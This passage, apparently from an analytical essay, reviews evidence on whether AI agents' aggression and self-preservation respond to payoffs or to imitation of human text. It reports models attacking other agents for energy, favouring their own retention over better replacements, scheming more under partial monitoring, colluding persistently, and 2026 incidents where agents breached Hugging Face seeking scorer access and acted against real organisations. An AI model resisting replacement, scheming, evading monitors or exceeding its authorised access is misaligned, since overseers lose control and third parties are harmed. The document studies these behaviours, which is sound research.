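In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey animal, and when one catches it, the other also receives a reward if it is nearby. The larger the reward for hunting together, the more often the agents caught the prey as a pair. The same learning method produced attacks in one game and cooperation in the other, depending on which behavior earned more reward.

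The agents learned nothing from human text, so imitation can't explain these results. An innate urge to dominate can't explain them either, because the agents had none and the researchers didn't reward attacks. The results count heavily against the view that only evolved creatures have any reason to use force when it benefits them.

An optimist could reply that training by reward is a form of selection, so these agents did evolve in the relevant sense. The replicator equation gives this reply some support. But developers also train today's leading models by reward, so the reply undermines the argument that AI will be peaceful because it never went through natural selection. The optimist would have to argue instead that developers will reward restraint. Developers may well try to, but the case for optimism would then depend on what they do rather than on the origin of aggression.

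The experiment is weaker evidence about planning. The researchers compared agents that had trained under different conditions, so the result shows that reward can shape habits to fit payoffs, but not that an agent recalculates when the payoffs change. All the agents also had the same goal, collecting apples, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals.

### The imitation objection

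Suppose a language model has learned from thousands of stories in which starving people attack each other. If it controls a starving character, it may make that character attack, because such stories usually continue that way. Its aggression would vary with scarcity, but only because human aggression does. On this account, the model has copied an evolved conditional drive from humans, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent that neither descended from humans nor learned from them would do.

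If the objection is right and a model is imitating rather than planning, its behaviour should change with the way people describe a situation, even when the payoffs stay the same. It should also track payoffs less well in situations that people rarely write about.

Even if the objection is right, a copied drive could do as much harm as one that the machine worked out for itself. LeCun argues that machines lack the desire to dominate because they did not evolve, but a machine that learns from human writing might acquire something like that desire.

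In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a model in which agents compete for food on a grid. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could gather food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

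In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Before one attack, an agent sent its victim a message apologizing and saying it needed energy to survive.

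All eight models faced the same payoffs, so payoffs alone can't explain why some attacked and others shared. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test, while the smaller Gemini model did. How each company trains its models seems at least as likely as size to explain the difference.

The researchers then added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The researchers interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But the added sentence changed neither the energy available nor the effect of an attack, and a change of wording could have this effect if the agent were imitating rather than planning. An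 agent that was planning might also behave differently if it concluded that death in a game didn't count.

All the attack rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

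Attacking also carried no stated cost or risk of failure, so the test can't show whether a cost would have restrained the attackers. The study did vary a cost in another experiment, where the researchers told agents to fetch treasure, sometimes along a safe route and sometimes across poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o went for the treasure in every trial on the safe route but in only a third of trials with poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for it every time in both conditions. The danger clearly affected what some models did, but they may have been imitating human stories, in which people often refuse to walk into poison. Masumori and Ikegami themselves think the models picked up survival-oriented reasoning from human text.

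### Facing replacement

A model that faces replacement has a more direct reason to protect itself than a character on a grid. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models on 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average. Each model judged the same decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it had that role but switching to the new one when the roles were reversed.

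A model that answered at random would favour its own side in both roles 25% of the time, and would argue against its own side in both roles equally often. The second pattern was extremely rare, so random answers can't explain the results. Most of the models favoured their own side in both roles more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

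The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 points better, and it shrank as the new system's advantage grew. When the gap was small, models in the old system's role often invented drawbacks of switching, but dismissed them in the new system's role. This fits the idea that a model protects itself when it gives up little by doing so.

This pattern also fits how a lawyer would argue for whichever side they were assigned, stretching the evidence when it was close and conceding more when it was not. Telling a model that it is the system in use may simply assign it a side. The models' survival was also not at stake, because their answers did not affect any real system.

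More reasoning generally reduced the bias, as the table shows.

| Model | Bias with less reasoning | Bias with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |

The bias fell when the models reasoned more, which suggests that much of it came from quick associations with the assigned role. If the models had protected themselves because they had reasoned that survival was useful, more reasoning might have strengthened the bias. But instrumental convergence doesn't necessarily predict self-preservation here. A model whose goal is for users to have the best system should step aside for a better one, and more reasoning could lead it to that conclusion. The bias also fell when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model and rose when they described it as a competitor. An agent pursuing its goals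 would respond this way if it expected a continuation to share them, but so would a model playing a human character who prefers an heir to a rival.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, built 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task, such as programming, and an opportunity to scheme, meaning to pursue some other aim in secret. They varied whether they gave the agent a long-term goal such as preserving itself, warned it that failure would lead to its replacement, offered it hints on how to scheme, or told it that someone was monitoring its actions or its reasoning.

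Across five agents, the long-term goal increased scheming most. This supports instrumental convergence less than it seems to, because the researchers directly gave the agents aims such as self-preservation and influence. An agent told to preserve itself may only be following instructions when it does so. To test convergence, the researchers would have to give an agent an unrelated goal and see whether it tried to preserve itself as a means of achieving that goal.

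Pressure, such as the threat of replacement, often led agents to reason about scheming without doing it. They may have been inhibited or predicted that scheming would fail, but some may have been unable to work out how to scheme. Hints made scheming much more common, and OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini schemed at high rates only when given detailed hints.

Several commercial models schemed more when they knew that someone was watching only their actions. This is harder to reconcile with a simple response to costs, because an agent that expects punishment should scheme less if monitoring makes detection more likely. Ruan and colleagues suggest that these models treated partial monitoring as an obstacle to work around. Telling the models about the monitoring may also have made the scenario resemble a story about an AI that outwits its overseers. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the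 scenarios didn't measure how much any model cared about being caught.

We can infer little about everyday use from the absolute rates, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed. People who checked a sample also rated the tasks 2.7 out of 4 for whether an agent could solve them with the tools provided, and an agent that can't finish a task honestly has more reason to try dishonest means. Comparisons between conditions are more informative, since the researchers could change one condition while keeping the rest of a scenario the same.

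Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation or misrepresented what they were doing. He attributes this to goal-directed behaviour combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. His explanation is plausible, but agents that had copied a survival instinct from humans could behave the same way. Conflicting instructions could also explain the behaviour. Migliarini and colleagues mention that two researchers criticised one report of shutdown resistance on those grounds, since an agent told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown has to disobey one of them.

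### Changing the penalty

Language models often play people in the experiments that vary a penalty most directly. *Law in Silico* (2025) has models simulate the citizens of an imaginary country and varies what they are told about punishment. Simulated crime rose sharply when the agents were told that people were rarely punished. It fell as the expected punishment grew, reaching zero in all three scenarios when serious consequences were likely.

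Payoff-dependence predicts this pattern, but imitation explains it just as well, because the models were supposed to behave like people. They also committed fewer simulated crimes when playing religious characters, although religion didn't change the stated punishment. The models had evidently learned how people expect citizens to respond to the law. We can't infer from this that a threat to something a model itself valued would deter it.

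Games with points avoid some of this difficulty, because the payoffs are explicit. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. An agent that cares only about its average penalty should choose the same way at all three scales and in every language, because neither scale nor language changes which option is better. But models often reversed their behaviour when the researchers switched from English to Vietnamese, so something in the text other than the payoffs must have affected their choices.

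But imitation doesn't explain everything either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each one it puts in, while the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

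When human players can punish each other, their contributions in the final round rise by about 12 tokens. Among language models of every size tested, the option of punishment lowered contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Models that faithfully imitated people would have contributed more. The models may still have responded to costs, because some of them punished the most generous players, and contributing less makes sense if generous players are punished while free-riders escape.

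Models trained to reason may respond more to penalties. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and a group that punished nobody. Reasoning models consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group that punished free-riders and cooperated. The difference suggests that training for reasoning made the agents better at finding the more profitable option, or more willing to take it. Imitation is a weaker explanation because both kinds of model learn from human text, but the models may also differ in other ways.

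An agent's history can also matter more than its present payoffs. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies agents that keep colluding after researchers remove the incentive or replace their partner. In one exploratory test, where the reward continued throughout, GPT-6-Luna agents had to decide whether to accept a partner's verdict without seeing the log that the rules required. Agents that had colluded before accepted 50 of 60 verdicts, while fresh agents accepted 5 of 60.

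A planner with no memory of earlier rounds would treat the two situations alike. One with a memory might reasonably expect a former accomplice to cooperate again, but that wouldn't explain collusion with a new partner after the reward had gone. Such persistence looks more like a habit, or like a model continuing the pattern in its own earlier text. Because of it, raising the penalty after agents have started to misbehave may work less well than raising it beforehand. However, none of the colluding agents covered up for its partner, and they truthfully told an auditor that the log had not arrived.

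### The incidents of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on real computers and trying to pass a test, so it is less natural to explain their behaviour as imitation of a survival story. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

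Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their work, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or login details more generally. About 60% seemed motivated mainly by learning about the scorer. The exact figures are uncertain because the investigators used AI to classify the motives and had no time to check the classifications closely.

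These motives fit instrumental convergence fairly well. The agents broke into another company's systems because they thought it might help them pass a test, and many sought access that would be useful for a range of purposes. The investigators found little sign that the agents wanted to dominate anyone. But some of this behaviour may have come from training rather than planning. OpenAI's agents had already used unauthorised message boards during training, so some may have learned that such behaviour was rewarded. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many helped others without benefiting their own task.

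The agents responded to what they believed the payoffs were. They had found a way to produce correct answers, but they thought the scorer would also check their method. The scorer would not have checked it, and according to the investigators the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. An agent that compares costs and benefits can therefore cause serious harm by misjudging them.

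Some agents took risks like those taken by animals with no future. The group needed volunteers for experiments that might end a volunteer's own run, and recruiters looked for agents with little of their computing budget left. One volunteer still had a large budget but apparently thought its task was hopeless. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," and concluded that sacrificing itself was rational. The agent explicitly compared payoffs, although written reasoning may not reveal what caused a model's choice. The recruiters' preference also complicates the evidence, because if they mostly asked agents with little budget left, most volunteers would have little left even if every agent was equally willing.

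Ethical concerns restrained a few agents. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to use email credentials from a hacked system to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. Carlsmith would call these inhibitions, but the investigators found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used.

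AISI concludes that the agents acted as they did to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led them to believe they could not succeed within the rules. This lowered the value of obeying them, much as an impossible task did for OpenAI's agents. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. It is also unclear to what extent the agents understood that the people they targeted were real.

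Neither incident shows that the agents were sensitive to costs, because nobody varied the costs. One model might take unauthorised action in 8% of runs whatever the penalty, while another might do so in 8% of runs when it expects no penalty and in 1% when it expects to be shut down. Both would misbehave at the same rate in an exercise without a stated penalty. To tell them apart, researchers would need to run the same exercise with and without the penalty.

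Researchers would also need many more runs, about 550 in each condition by the usual statistical standards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%. They could do this safely in a sealed simulation, varying the chance of being caught separately from the benefit of cheating. A language model's response might still be learned from human text, so it would help to repeat the experiment with agents like those in Gathering, which learn only from reward. If researchers trained such agents on different, unrelated goals and then changed how much an agent loses by attacking, they could test whether the agents recalculate and whether agents with different goals respond in the same direction.
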